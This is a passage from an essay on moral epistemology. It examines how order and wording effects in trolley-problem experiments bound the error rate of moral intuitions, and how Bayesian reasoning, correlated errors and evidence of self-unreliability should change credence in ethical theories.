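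The table applies these bounds to two results, and its numbers are people out of 100. For Switch, "yes" means approving of turning the trolley. Of the students Lanteri and colleagues tested, 94% approved when Switch came first and 78% approved when it came after Push. For Loop, "yes" means disagreeing that one may redirect the trolley. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, 56% disagreed when Loop came after Push and 34% disagreed when it came after Switch.

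| Answers | Switch, fewest flips | Switch, most flips | Loop, fewest flips | Loop, most flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in both orders | 78 | 72 | 34 | 0 |
| Yes only in the order with more yes answers | 16 | 22 | 22 | 56 |
| Yes only in the other order | 0 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| No in both orders | 6 | 0 | 44 | 10 |
| **Flip rate** | **16%** | **28%** | **22%** | **90%** |

The range for Switch is narrow because nearly everyone approved in both groups, leaving little room for opposite changes to cancel out. Opinion on Loop was more evenly divided, so we can learn very little from the same kind of experiment about how many people would flip. Across the 30 effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey, the lower bounds average 20% and the upper bounds 69%.

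Demaree-Cotton's figure is always the lower bound on the flip rate, because her calculation assumes that nobody moves against the trend. She says explicitly that people who gave the answer their frame does not favor would have given it under the other frame too. The assumption also affects how we should interpret experiments that find no difference, where she suggests that the rate of unchanged verdicts could be close to 100%. But in Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, 46% of one group and 48% of the other approved of pushing the man, which is compatible with any flip rate from 2% to 94%.

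A change in wording may move some people against the overall trend. In Tobia and colleagues' experiment with the traveler and the villagers, changing "you" to "Jim" made undergraduates more likely to say that the traveler was obliged to shoot, and philosophers less likely. If we take the original figures at face value, in a sample with equal numbers of each group, 27.5% would have said yes about "you" and 31% about Jim. That gap is less than 4 points, although the wording would have changed the verdicts of at least 30% of the sample. Since a larger study found no such effect in either group, the example shows only how opposite shifts could cancel out.

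The upper bounds are also unrealistic. A flip rate of 90% for Loop would require that nobody rejects redirecting the trolley in both orders, but some people presumably object to it in either order. Without further evidence, a flip rate somewhat above the gap between the groups is more plausible than one near the upper bound.

McDonald and colleagues also say that their meta-analysis shows moral intuitions to be less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but the effects they found are too small to support this. On an evenly divided question, their average effect of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 22 points, close to her average of 20, and their estimate corrected for publication bias corresponds to only about 10. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they studied positive and negative wording, whereas she mostly surveyed order effects. Their objection to inferring a flip rate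 from a gap is much stronger than their claim that the effects are larger.

### From flips to errors

Even an exact flip rate would not be an error rate. Suppose that the question has one true answer, that everyone answers yes or no, and that the difference between the frames is morally irrelevant. Someone who flips is then right under one frame and wrong under the other. Someone who does not flip is either right under both or wrong under both. If people meet the two frames equally often:

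average error rate = half the flip rate + share of people wrong under both frames

The average error rate is therefore at least half the flip rate. A flip rate of 20% means that at least 10% of verdicts are false. As Andow points out, flips alone can never show that more than half of verdicts are false, because one of the two answers would be true even if everyone flipped. An experimenter would have to find a flip rate of 90% to reach Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold of 0.45 in this way.

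Demaree-Cotton compares her 80% with the 55% reliability that Sinnott-Armstrong considers too low. This comparison is too harsh on intuitions because only half the answers of people who flip are false, but too generous because it treats answers that stay the same as true. Andow warns against confusing consistency with reliability, since people can consistently give the wrong answer. For example, if a dislike of physical contact misleads people about Push, it probably does so whether they see Push first or second. Neither an order experiment nor one that varied the wording but kept the push would detect this error.

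Disagreement within a group can imply more error than flips do. On average across the two orders, 86% of Lanteri and colleagues' students approved of turning the trolley, so 14% of their verdicts were false if turning it is acceptable, and 86% were false if it is not. These figures hold wherever the flip rate lies between 16% and 28%. For Loop, an average of 45% disagreed that redirecting the trolley is permissible, so either 45% or 55% of the verdicts were false. Either way, the error rate reaches Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold, but it would do so even if order had no effect, because people are almost evenly divided about the case.

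A philosopher would find it harder to dismiss a flip in their own verdict than disagreement from other people, who they might say have thought less about the case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) make this point in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* about people who change their minds over time. Someone who gives incompatible answers on two days in effect disagrees with themselves, and cannot say that the other party is less competent.

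The frame may still make one answer better than the other. In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, a later commentary on a book by May, Demaree-Cotton rejects an assumption from her original paper, that if a belief depends on an irrelevant factor, a defective process produced it. Her counterexample is a person whom an experimenter makes angry about something unrelated. The anger makes the next moral question seem important, so the person considers it carefully and concludes that the act was wrong. If the experimenter had made them cheerful instead, they would have daydreamed and absent-mindedly approved of the act. Demaree-Cotton thinks the careful verdict is justified even though it depends on an irrelevant mood.

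She is right that a flip does not show that both verdicts are badly founded. But one of them is still false, so the minimum for average error holds. The example shows that most of the errors may occur under one frame. This could help someone who knows which frame makes people think more carefully. For Switch and Push, however, researchers disagree about whether seeing the earlier case informs people or misleads them.

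### Asking the same people twice

Experimenters can narrow the range of possible flip rates by giving the same people both frames, but few have done so for moral judgments. In McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis, 19 articles used this design and 86 gave the two wordings to different people. In *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect this way. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately show how extensive the effects are, and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments, a more modest claim than the one Sinnott-Armstrong made about intuitions in general in 2008.

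Landy and colleagues also found reversals within the same people, and they report that some people were systematically more susceptible than others. Comparing group averages can hide this kind of difference.

Testing the same people twice introduces a new difficulty, because some will change their answers even if the frame stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how many do. They gave 288 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save others, and asked whether the agent should do it. People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, with "Neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they answered again, with the dilemmas in the same order. The researchers had changed the characters' names to make people less likely to remember their first answers. A week after that, 241 of them answered a third time.

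The table shows the share of people whose rating crossed the midpoint, a change the researchers call a reversal. It also gives the correlation between the first and second ratings, which would be 1 if the second ratings followed perfectly from the first.

| Dilemma | Correlation, first and second ratings | Reversals, first to second | Reversals, second to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant: kill a patient for organs | 0.61 | 8% | 6% |
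| Footbridge (Push) | 0.72 | 10% | 7% |
| Baby: smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 0.74 | 12% | 10% |
| Shark: divert a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 16% | 17% |
| Expedition: kill a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 16% | 15% |
| Gas: divert poisonous gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 20% | 16% |
| **Average** | **0.66** | **14%** | **12%** |

Most of these reversals were substantial. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.6 points on a scale whose ends are 6 points apart. People also seem to have rarely reversed because they thought of new reasons. Those who said reflection or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. People who reversed in the first week were also more likely to reverse again in the second, whereas a considered change of mind would normally last.

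Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that some of the reversals may be mistakes in answering, such as misreading the scale, rather than changes in moral judgment. But the instability does not seem to be limited to dilemmas. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) expected judgments about sacrificing people to be less stable than answers to two general questionnaires about morality, but found that all three were about equally stable.

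This baseline matters for any experiment that shows the same people different frames at different times. No retest figure for Loop is available here, so suppose that the average of 14% applies to it. Suppose too that order changes the verdicts of 22% of people, all in the same direction, and that they are no more or less likely than others to waver. If experimenters tested everyone in both orders a week apart, the share who changed their verdict would be:

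0.22 × 0.86 + 0.78 × 0.14 = 0.30

The first product is the share of people whom the order moves and who do not waver back, and the second is the share whom the order does not move but who waver anyway. Order therefore does not account for the whole 30%. Subtracting the 14% baseline leaves 16% of people as the extra changes that order produced. This is lower than the true flip rate of 22% because wavering also undoes some of the flips. Under the example's assumptions, dividing the 16% by 1 − 2 × 0.14 corrects for this and recovers the 22%.

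In real data, the people who waver may well be the ones whom frames influence, which would make the correction inexact. The baseline also has to come from comparable people judging the same case, since reversals were more than twice as common for Gas as for Transplant. The best design would randomly assign people to see either the same frame twice or two different frames, with the same interval between sessions.

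Random wavering affects both randomly assigned groups, so it makes their answers noisier without creating a systematic difference between them. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't need a baseline subtracted from it.

An estimate of how often verdicts are false, whatever the cause, should also include the baseline rate of reversal. Someone who reverses their verdict on the same case was wrong on one of the two occasions, provided that both answers express what they thought at the time. If 14% of people reverse within a week with no change of frame, the average error rate is at least 7%. In the example with Loop, 30% changed their verdict between sessions, so at least 15% of the verdicts were false.

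### Changes in strength

Andow argues that counting flips also misses cases where a frame makes an intuition stronger or weaker without reversing it. These cases matter because philosophers take the strength of intuitions into account when they choose between theories. He imagines two people who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits one is not entitled to and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first claim and weakly about the second, while Jane feels the reverse. Although they share both intuitions, they are likely to end up with different views about a just benefits system.

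Even a temporary influence could have lasting consequences. Suppose a student's class on climate change always comes straight after one on reproductive ethics, and this order weakens the student's intuitions about what we owe to future generations. The student may then dismiss an argument they would otherwise have found persuasive, and choose a different topic to write about and later specialize in.

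Andow cites studies that used rating scales as evidence. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, agreement that Karl should act in the Trap case averaged 3.24 out of 6 when the series began with Switch and 2.12 when it began with Push. Both averages are on the "should not" side of the scale, but the second is much further from the middle, and the effect is fairly large (d = 0.74). The share who disagreed with the action also rose from 52% to 80%, so part of the change in the average must come from people who crossed the midpoint, not just from people who held the same verdict more strongly.

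The retest study shows more directly that the strength of a judgement can change while the verdict stays the same, though the study did not vary the frame. On average, 49% of ratings changed between the first two sessions. Reversals accounted for 14 percentage points of this, and moves to or from the midpoint for another 11. The remaining 24 or so were changes in strength on the same side of the scale. These changes in strength were about as likely to be towards the middle as towards the ends, so people were not simply becoming more confident.

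Jennifer Cole Wright found that people are more confident about the cases on which their yes-or-no answers are stable, which might suggest that framing affects strong intuitions less. Andow replies that the same pattern would appear even if framing shifted strong and weak intuitions by the same amount, because a small shift is enough to move a weak intuition across the midpoint between yes and no.

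Andow suggests that philosophers could rely on the direction of their intuitions and ignore their strength. The drawback is that a faint suspicion that an act is wrong would then count as much as a firm conviction that it is right. He also doubts that philosophers could fully ignore strength, since they often weigh intuitions against each other without noticing.

### Several frames at once

Experiments usually vary one frame at a time. Outside the laboratory, several may be present at once, such as the wording of a case, the case read before it, and the reader's mood. Demaree-Cotton recognizes that such combinations could make verdicts less stable than her average suggests, but when she wrote, she knew of no study of them.

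If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five frames it would be 67%. But if the same 20% of people were susceptible to every frame and everyone else to none, the chance would stay at 20% however many frames there were. Frames that push in opposite directions could also cancel each other out.

The retest study is some evidence about which of these is closer to the truth. In the first week, 46% of participants reversed on none of the six dilemmas, 33% on one, and 21% on two or more. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on any given dilemma, about 41% would have reversed on none, close to the actual figure. Instability over time is therefore not confined to a small group of erratic people. If the same is true of susceptibility to frames, which the study did not test, several frames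 together could affect considerably more verdicts than any one alone.

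## How an error rate changes the credence given to a theory

Bayes' rule determines how much a verdict should change someone's credence in a theory, given an estimate of how often the verdict is false. In the opening example, the feeling that Push is wrong raised credence in double effect from 0.5 to 0.8. The probabilities used there, 0.8 and 0.2, amount to assuming that people judge Push correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it is wrong.

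### The discount for a single verdict

Call the error rate *e*, and suppose it is the same in both directions, so that people mistake right acts for wrong ones as often as the reverse. If Push is wrong, it strikes a person as wrong with probability 1 − *e*. If Push is right, it still strikes them as wrong with probability *e*. So when one theory implies that Push is wrong and its rival implies that it is right, the verdict "wrong" favors the first theory by:

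likelihood ratio = (1 − *e*) / *e*

The table shows what one such verdict does to a credence that starts at 0.5 and to one that starts at 0.1.

| Error rate | Likelihood ratio | New credence, starting from 0.5 | New credence, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

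A verdict stops being evidence only when the error rate *e* reaches 0.5, where it is no more reliable than a coin toss. Framing effects therefore weaken verdicts as evidence but rarely make them worthless. Even at 0.45, the rate at which Sinnott-Armstrong considers a belief unjustified, a verdict is still weak evidence.

Since the average error rate is at least half the flip rate, a flip rate of *f* limits the likelihood ratio to (2 − *f*) / *f*. The flip rate for Switch among the students in Lanteri and colleagues' study was between 16% and 28%, so the limit is between 11.5 and 6.1. For Loop, the flip rate could be anywhere from 22% to 90%, so the limit is between 8.1 and 1.2. The true ratios may be much lower, because people can also be wrong under both frames.

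How much someone should change their credence on learning of a framing effect depends on the error rate they had already assumed. Someone who took the error rate *e* to be 0.1 and now thinks it is 0.2 should lower their credence from 0.90 to 0.80, while someone who had assumed 0.2 all along has nothing to correct. Discounting a verdict can only undo some or all of the change it made to their credence. If someone started with a credence of 0.1 in double effect and then found their verdict on Push to be worthless, they should return to 0.1 and go no lower, because discrediting evidence against consequentialism doesn't provide evidence for it.

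The final chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) works through a calculation of this kind. The book is about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, and it largely sets aside what credences people should have, but this chapter discusses the value of "moral information", which includes intuitions, arguments and experiences. In the example, the head of a foundation has to choose between paying for malaria nets and campaigning for cage-free conditions for hens. Her credence that the hens' conditions matter morally is only 1%, but if they do, the campaign does 38 times as much good as the nets. She can consult the philosophical literature, which she believes is right 90% of the time.

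If the literature favors the hens, her credence should rise to 8.3%. That is still low, because she started out so doubtful that a false positive is much more likely than a true one. Her credence would rise to 2.9% if the literature were right 75% of the time, and to 2.3% if it were right 70% of the time. The campaign is the better choice only if her credence exceeds 1/38, or about 2.6%, so a literature that is right 70% of the time would more than double her credence without changing what she should do.

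### When the frame is known

The formula assumes that errors are equally common in both directions, but a frame usually pushes people in one direction. Someone who knows which frame they have seen should correct for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that under a certain wording 95% of people say "wrong" when the act is wrong and 40% say "wrong" when it isn't. The verdict "wrong" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, in favor of the act being wrong. The verdict "not wrong" is much stronger evidence, because 60% of people give it when it is true and only 5% when it is false, a ratio of 12 in favor of the act not being wrong.

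The table also includes a second wording that influences people equally strongly in the opposite direction, and the case of someone who doesn't know which of the two wordings they have read.

| Frame | Verdict | Probability if the act is wrong | Probability if it is not wrong | What the verdict supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors "wrong" | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.40 | Wrong, 2.4 to 1 |
| Favors "wrong" | Not wrong | 0.05 | 0.60 | Not wrong, 12 to 1 |
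| Favors "not wrong" | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.05 | Wrong, 12 to 1 |
| Favors "not wrong" | Not wrong | 0.40 | 0.95 | Not wrong, 2.4 to 1 |
| Unknown | Wrong | 0.775 | 0.225 | Wrong, 3.4 to 1 |
| Unknown | Not wrong | 0.225 | 0.775 | Not wrong, 3.4 to 1 |

Someone who ignores the frame and uses the average error rate of 22.5% would give too much weight to verdicts that the frame encourages and far too little to verdicts that go against it. If seeing Push first makes people judge Switch too harshly, then approval of turning the trolley from someone who has just condemned Push is unusually strong evidence that turning it is permissible.

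Judging the case under both wordings gives better evidence still. If the errors under the two wordings are independent, a person who says "wrong" both times has evidence of 2.4 × 12, or about 28 to 1, that the act is wrong. A person whose answer follows the frame each time has evidence of 1 to 1, because the two verdicts cancel. If someone merely repeats their first answer, the second adds no evidence.

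Real numbers for this table are hard to get. An experiment can measure how many people disapprove of Switch in each order, but the table requires the percentage who disapprove when the act is wrong and the percentage who disapprove when it is right. To know which of these an experiment has measured, we would have to know already whether turning the trolley is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues assume equal error rates in both directions to keep the arithmetic simple. They leave open whether philosophical argument more often leads people to condemn innocent acts or to excuse wrong ones. They are right that unequal rates fit the same framework, but the table shows that unequal rates can change the result considerably.

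### When verdicts share their errors

Philosophers seldom rely on a single case. Five verdicts with a likelihood ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, if their errors are independent. Errors are independent if, given the truth about the cases, an error in one verdict does not change the probability of an error in another. But if one cause makes all five verdicts right or wrong together, the other four add no evidence to the first, and the ratio stays at 4.

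Most real sets of verdicts probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is some chance that a single cause determines all five verdicts, and that otherwise they are independent. In either case, each verdict is wrong 20% of the time.

| Chance that the five verdicts share one cause | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 |
| 1% | 143 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 50% | 5.6 |
| 100% | 4 |

A 10% chance of a shared cause removes most of the extra evidence. By comparison, raising the error rate from 20% to 30% while keeping the verdicts independent would lower the ratio from 1,024 to 69. Philosophers should therefore worry more about a small chance that several intuitions have a common source than about a considerable increase in the error rate of each.

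The survey post *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* describes the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg's example of litmus strips that show the right color only 51% of the time. One strip is almost useless, but by testing a liquid with enough strips, a chemist can become as confident as they like about whether it is an acid. It would take about 5,700 strips to expect odds of 99 to 1. This works only if the strips fail independently. If the whole batch came from a contaminated vat, testing more strips from it would not help.

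Beckstead (2013) makes the same point with two compasses. The needle of the first wavers around north, erring equally often on either side, so anyone who watches it for long enough can work out where north is. The needle of the second wavers around a direction in which the first happened to point at one moment. A single look at the second compass still gives some evidence of where north is, but no amount of watching will reveal how far the midpoint of its wavering is from north.

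Many philosophical counterexamples come in families, such as the variants of Push in which the agent sacrifices one person with his own hands. If an aversion to violent contact distorts the verdict on one of them, it probably distorts the others too. Beckstead concludes that further close variants add practically no information, but they can be informative if they differ in ways that test the suspected error. For example, disapproval of Drop, where a trapdoor replaces the shove, is evidence that physical contact does not fully explain disapproval of Push.

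Similar limits apply to averaging over people and orders. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* people's ratings is only as precise as the average of this many people whose errors are independent:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors in people's intuitions have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, a thousand people provide about as much evidence as five people whose errors are independent. Averaging their answers removes random wavering but not biases that push everyone in the same direction.

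Showing half the participants each order does not necessarily remove the order effect from the average. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's respondents gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push, with higher numbers meaning harsher judgments. The overall average of 3.7 is a fair summary if the two orders distort judgment equally in opposite directions. If people judge Switch most accurately when they see it alone, 3.7 is half a point too harsh. If they learn something important about Switch from seeing Push first, it is half a point too lenient.

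### Intuitions as noisy data

Beckstead builds these ideas into a general account of how to choose a moral theory, based on the problem of fitting a curve to measurements. If the data are consistent, a curve can always be drawn through every point on a graph. But if the measurements contain errors, such a curve usually predicts new points worse than a smoother one that misses some of the old points, a problem statisticians call overfitting. A moral theory can overfit too. If a philosopher adds a clause to accommodate every intuition, some clauses may reflect only the order in which the philosopher thought of the cases.

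Beckstead insists that this is more than an analogy. In his account, intuitions about cases and principles are the data, and moral theories are hypotheses that might explain them. Each theory must be combined with a hypothesis about what causes people's errors, since together they determine how probable the data are. A theory's plausibility before anyone looks at the data depends on background beliefs about the nature of morality, standards such as simplicity, and what he calls basic hunches. The more error someone expects in the data, the more they should rely on these prior considerations.

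A few counterexamples should therefore rarely be enough to reject a theory that otherwise does well. Beckstead considers a counterexample from a process that is right 60% of the time. If that were the only evidence, nobody should have a credence above 0.4 in a theory that conflicts with it. But suppose other evidence has already raised someone's credence to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The counterexample divides the odds by 1.5, which leaves 6 to 1, a credence of 0.86. Three counterexamples with independent errors would lower the credence from 0.9 to 0.73, while three that share the same error would lower it only to 0.86. Beckstead says he has seen philosophers reject double effect primarily because of Loop, a single case in which order considerably influences judgments.

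Beckstead makes an exception for counterexamples that reveal an implication the theory's supporters never intended, differ greatly from the cases they had in mind, and concern something about which people have firm opinions. His example is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare. In one imagined world, everyone suffers terribly. A second contains the same people suffering just as much, plus many more who suffer slightly less. Average welfare is higher in the second world, so the theory implies that it is better. Beckstead thinks this is a very strong reason to abandon the theory, and it is hard to see which framing effect could explain away the intuition that the second world is not better.

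Beckstead uses an example from mathematics to argue that methods for handling measurement errors could apply to ethics even if ethics, unlike physics, does not rest on observation. Suppose a person wants to know whether every differentiable function is continuous but cannot prove it, and has only a fallible way of testing individual functions. If the test fails 20% of the time and its errors are independent, running it a hundred times on one function will settle whether that function is continuous. If it always fails on certain kinds of function, repeating it on those functions is pointless. This reasoning is sound in mathematics, which does not rest on observation either, so a lack of observation does not make it unsuitable for ethics. Some psychological evidence also suggests that probability is a natural way to represent moral confidence. *Moral Bayesianism* reports experiments testing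 whether people's confidence in moral judgments obeys the addition rule of probability. In this respect, moral confidence was more like confidence in ordinary beliefs than like the strength of desires.

The weakest part of Beckstead's advice concerns the priors. He himself says that people's judgments about general principles are also less reliable than most believe. A hunch that morality must be simple, or that only welfare matters, may come from the same education and temperament as the verdicts it is supposed to correct. Bayes' rule gives the prior more influence when the data are poor, but it doesn't make the prior more accurate. Someone who expects serious errors in both the prior and the data should be less sure of every theory, including the one their priors favor.

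### Evidence about one's own unreliability

The argument so far depends on the premise that learning how often people's judgments go wrong is a reason to be less confident in one's own. Some philosophers deny this. In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield (2022) discusses a detective who begins with a credence of 0.5 in the guilt of each of two suspects. After studying the evidence all night, the detective correctly concludes that one of them, Lucy, stole the jewels. A trusted colleague then points out that the detective's late-night conclusions have been no more accurate than chance. Many philosophers think the detective should go back to 0.5.

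Ordinary Bayesian updating does not return the detective's credence in Lucy's guilt to 0.5. The evidence about the theft, such as the fingerprints and a letter, does point to Lucy. The detective's tiredness has no bearing on who took the jewels, so adding it to the evidence leaves Lucy just as likely to be guilty. Philosophers who want the detective to return to 0.5 therefore usually add a rule that people must set aside the reasoning in question when they assess whether they got it right. Without such a rule, the detective could reason that the evidence shows Lucy did it, so this must have been a night when tiredness did not cause a mistake.

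Such a rule may require too much doubt. People who set aside all reasoning from past to future experience cannot show that the sun will rise tomorrow, but hardly anyone thinks they should stop believing that it will. David Christensen and Katia Vavova try to avoid this result by requiring a positive reason to suspect an error. The bad track record gives the detective such a reason. Someone who doubts all reasoning about the future has no independent grounds for trusting it, but also none for thinking it mistaken.

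Schoenfield argues that the distinction between having a reason to suspect an error and lacking a reason to trust oneself cannot help someone decide what to believe. The detective must decide either with or without the disputed reasoning. If the detective uses it, Lucy's guilt looks nearly certain, and setting the reasoning aside looks like throwing away good evidence. If the detective doesn't use it, the reasoning has already been set aside, and the detective can only conclude that the belief is unsupported. Either way, the answer depends on where the detective starts, and the distinction doesn't affect it.

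She thinks that people in cases like the detective's may either lower their confidence or keep it, and that reasoning aimed at the truth cannot settle which they should do. She does not conclude that we should all become sceptics, or that the detective should ignore the colleague. If this also holds for moral intuitions, a philosopher who learns about order effects may discount the verdict on Switch but need not.

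Whether it holds depends on what the evidence is. In *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, Musschenga (2010) distinguishes two views of how intuitions justify beliefs. According to Robert Audi and Russ Shafer-Landau, some moral propositions are self-evident, and understanding them properly is enough to justify believing them. According to Michael Huemer, an intuition is a kind of appearance, and it justifies a belief much as a visual experience does.

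If the evidence is that Push appears wrong, we can discount it without a special rule. A framing study is then ordinary evidence about how well such appearances indicate the truth, just as testing a thermometer in melting ice might show that it reads too high. The discount formula treats intuitions this way. Someone who instead believes they have directly grasped that Push is wrong is in the detective's position, and can say that the studies describe other people's mistakes.

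That reply is less attractive for Switch. Someone who has just condemned Push may believe they have grasped that turning the trolley is wrong, while someone who saw Switch first may believe they have grasped that it is permissible. Each can dismiss the order effect as a problem for the other, but at least one of them is mistaken. Musschenga defends the more modest position that people can claim some justification for an intuition if they know what might distort it and are willing to reconsider when there are signs of distortion.

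Another of Schoenfield's examples suggests a practical reason to discount some verdicts. Someone programming a robot to explore Mars may suspect that it will calculate no better than chance when its battery is low. They would want it to discard calculations it makes in that state, but not to discard its beliefs about Earth merely because it has never been there. Schoenfield warns that the robot could not justify this policy from its own perspective. But a philosopher deciding how to treat verdicts on cases they have not yet considered is more like the programmer. They have no verdict to defend yet, and can decide to discount verdicts reached under conditions known to cause errors, without doubting everything else.

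### What the numbers depend on

The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody knows *e*. Musschenga describes an experiment by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis in which people read 48 pieces of information about four apartments and then evaluated the apartments. One apartment had mostly good features and another mostly bad ones, so the researchers could tell who had judged well. A similar experiment might be possible for some moral decisions, such as which patient should receive a donor heart, if everyone agreed that it should go to the one who needs it most. But on questions such as the genetic modification of animals, and in the trolley cases, people disagree about the criteria themselves, so researchers have no agreed way to tell who has judged well.

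Confidence in an answer is a poor substitute for checking it. The survey post cites research suggesting that people's confidence in an answer reflects how many others would give it, rather than whether it is correct. People can be very sure of popular mistakes, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. MacAskill and colleagues report that when people say they are 98% certain of something, they are wrong about 30% of the time, which means the odds that they are right are about 2.3 to 1 rather than 49 to 1. These figures come from questions with known answers. MacAskill and colleagues reasonably infer that people are probably overconfident in ethics too, but the inference does not provide a figure for any particular moral verdict.

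Known framing effects also reveal only some of the errors in moral intuitions. Beckstead compares biases to pellets that a child has spilled on a carpet. If we find more large pellets than small ones, that may be because the small ones are harder to see. Moral biases are harder to detect than errors about facts, so he expects that many remain undiscovered.

Uncertainty about the error rate *e* of a whole class of intuitions can weaken the combined evidence from several verdicts, much as a shared error does. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the error rate for a set of five verdicts is 0.1 or 0.4. For a single verdict, they can use the average of 0.25, which gives a ratio of 3. If the five verdicts were independent with a known error rate of 0.25, their combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243. But if the rate is high for one of them, it is high for all of them, so the correct combined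 ratio is only about 65.

The formula also assumes that what seems right to people depends on what is right. Moral theories are only about what is right. Simple consequentialism implies that the bystander should push the hiker, but not how people will feel about it. Setting *e* at 0.2 assumes that people's feelings about Push depend on whether pushing is really wrong. If culture or evolution would have produced the same aversion whether or not pushing is wrong, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, however stable it is across frames.

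Supporters of rival theories may accept the same experiments but disagree about how probable each theory makes an intuition. A consequentialist can argue that a strong aversion to shoving people is useful, because shoving usually does more harm than good, and that Push would therefore seem wrong to most people even if it were right. If the probability that Push seems wrong given consequentialism is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the probability given double effect stays at 0.8, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.3. A believer in double effect has a different reason to lower the ratio, because it is unclear whether the doctrine condemns Push. If there is a 70% chance that it does, and the error rate *e* is 0.2, the probability that Push seems wrong given double effect is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the ratio falls from 4 to 3.1.

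The consequentialist needs support for the figure of 0.6 beyond the fact that it protects the theory, and experiments can provide some. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's respondents gave average ratings of 3.2 for Switch, 4.8 for Drop and 5.5 for Push when they saw that case first. Replacing the shove in Push with the trapdoor in Drop removed 0.7 of the 2.3 points between Push and Switch. If physical contact is morally irrelevant, those 0.7 points are an error. The remaining 1.6 points could reflect a real moral difference between the cases or some other error, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

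## Which intuitions and which theories lose the most support

Framing affects some moral intuitions much more than others. A theory loses the most support if it depends on intuitions that shift easily and that rival theories do not predict.

### Confident judgments

People may be able to tell which of their own intuitions are unstable. Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, answers sceptics who argue that nobody can predict which intuitions will shift. In two studies, people's intuitions about particular cases were often stable, and people had some awareness of which ones were. Order had less effect on the judgments they were confident about. A philosopher could therefore discount hesitant judgments more than confident ones, without an experiment on each case.

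Confidence may indicate how likely a verdict is to shift, but people can be confident of something false, and they would then give the same wrong answer under every frame. Wiegmann and Waldmann's cases with 1,000 lives at stake also suggest that confidence doesn't explain why Push is steadier than Switch.

### Intuitions about what counts for and against an act

W. D. Ross thought that people know by intuition that certain facts count for or against an act, such as the fact that it would break a promise. He denied that anyone can know what they ought to do, even after weighing all these facts. Philip Stratton-Lake, a philosopher sympathetic to Ross, predicted that framing would not affect intuitions about which facts count for or against an act. Someone who can't decide whether to turn the trolley presumably still thinks that the one death counts against turning it and the five lives count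 in favor.

James Andow tested this prediction in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (2018). Participants in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with two statements, that the bystander's death counts against acting and that saving the five counts in favor. In two experiments with about 200 people each, changing the person deciding from "Abigail" to "you" made no detectable difference. A third experiment, with 98 people, used the disease problem. Wording clearly affected agreement with only one of four statements about the two programs. When the statement described 400 people as "not being saved", 74% agreed that this counted against the safe program, compared with 92% when it described them as "dying".

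Andow's other three experiments, with 866 people in total, varied the order of cases and made the question clearer each time. The second first asked people whether the act was permissible. The third told them to set aside their final decision and asked whether each fact was "at least one moral reason" for or against acting.

Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many of Andow's participants had misread "counts in favour" as meaning that Abigail should act. Dabbagh reran two of the experiments, giving some people the original wording and others a clarified version. The clarified version gave instructions and a practice question about buying a watch, then asked whether the person in the story should act. It then asked whether saving the five was a positive aspect of the act that, "evaluated on its own", counted in favor of it. People could answer only "agree"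 or "disagree".

The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement about Switch, depending on whether they had just considered Push.

| Experiment | Five lives count in favor: Switch first | Five lives count in favor: after Push | One death counts against: Switch first | One death counts against: after Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andow, original wording | 82% | 69% | 71% | 66% |
| Andow, permissibility question first | 90% | 78% | 73% | 70% |
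| Andow, "at least one moral reason" | 93% | 75% | 90% | 78% |
| Dabbagh, original wording | 91% | 62% | 56% | 64% |
| Dabbagh, clarified wording | 95% | 93% | 86% | 87% |

Andow describes the effects as minor and thinks it is now up to critics to show that these intuitions are unstable. That seems generous to Ross, because the gaps of 12 to 18 points over the five lives are about as large as the 16-point gap that Lanteri and colleagues found in approval of turning the trolley. Andow also found an inconsistency unrelated to order. In one experiment, about one person in five said that the same fact counted in Switch but not in Push, or the reverse.

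In the first rerun, with 427 people, the clarified wording raised agreement from 70% to 90% and cut the share of inconsistent answers from 23% to 10%. In the second, with 399 people, it reduced the order effect on the five lives from 29 points to 2, and the groups were large enough to rule out anything close to the original effect. Only about 90% of participants solved a simple puzzle about who was shortest, so carelessness may account for much of the remaining disagreement.

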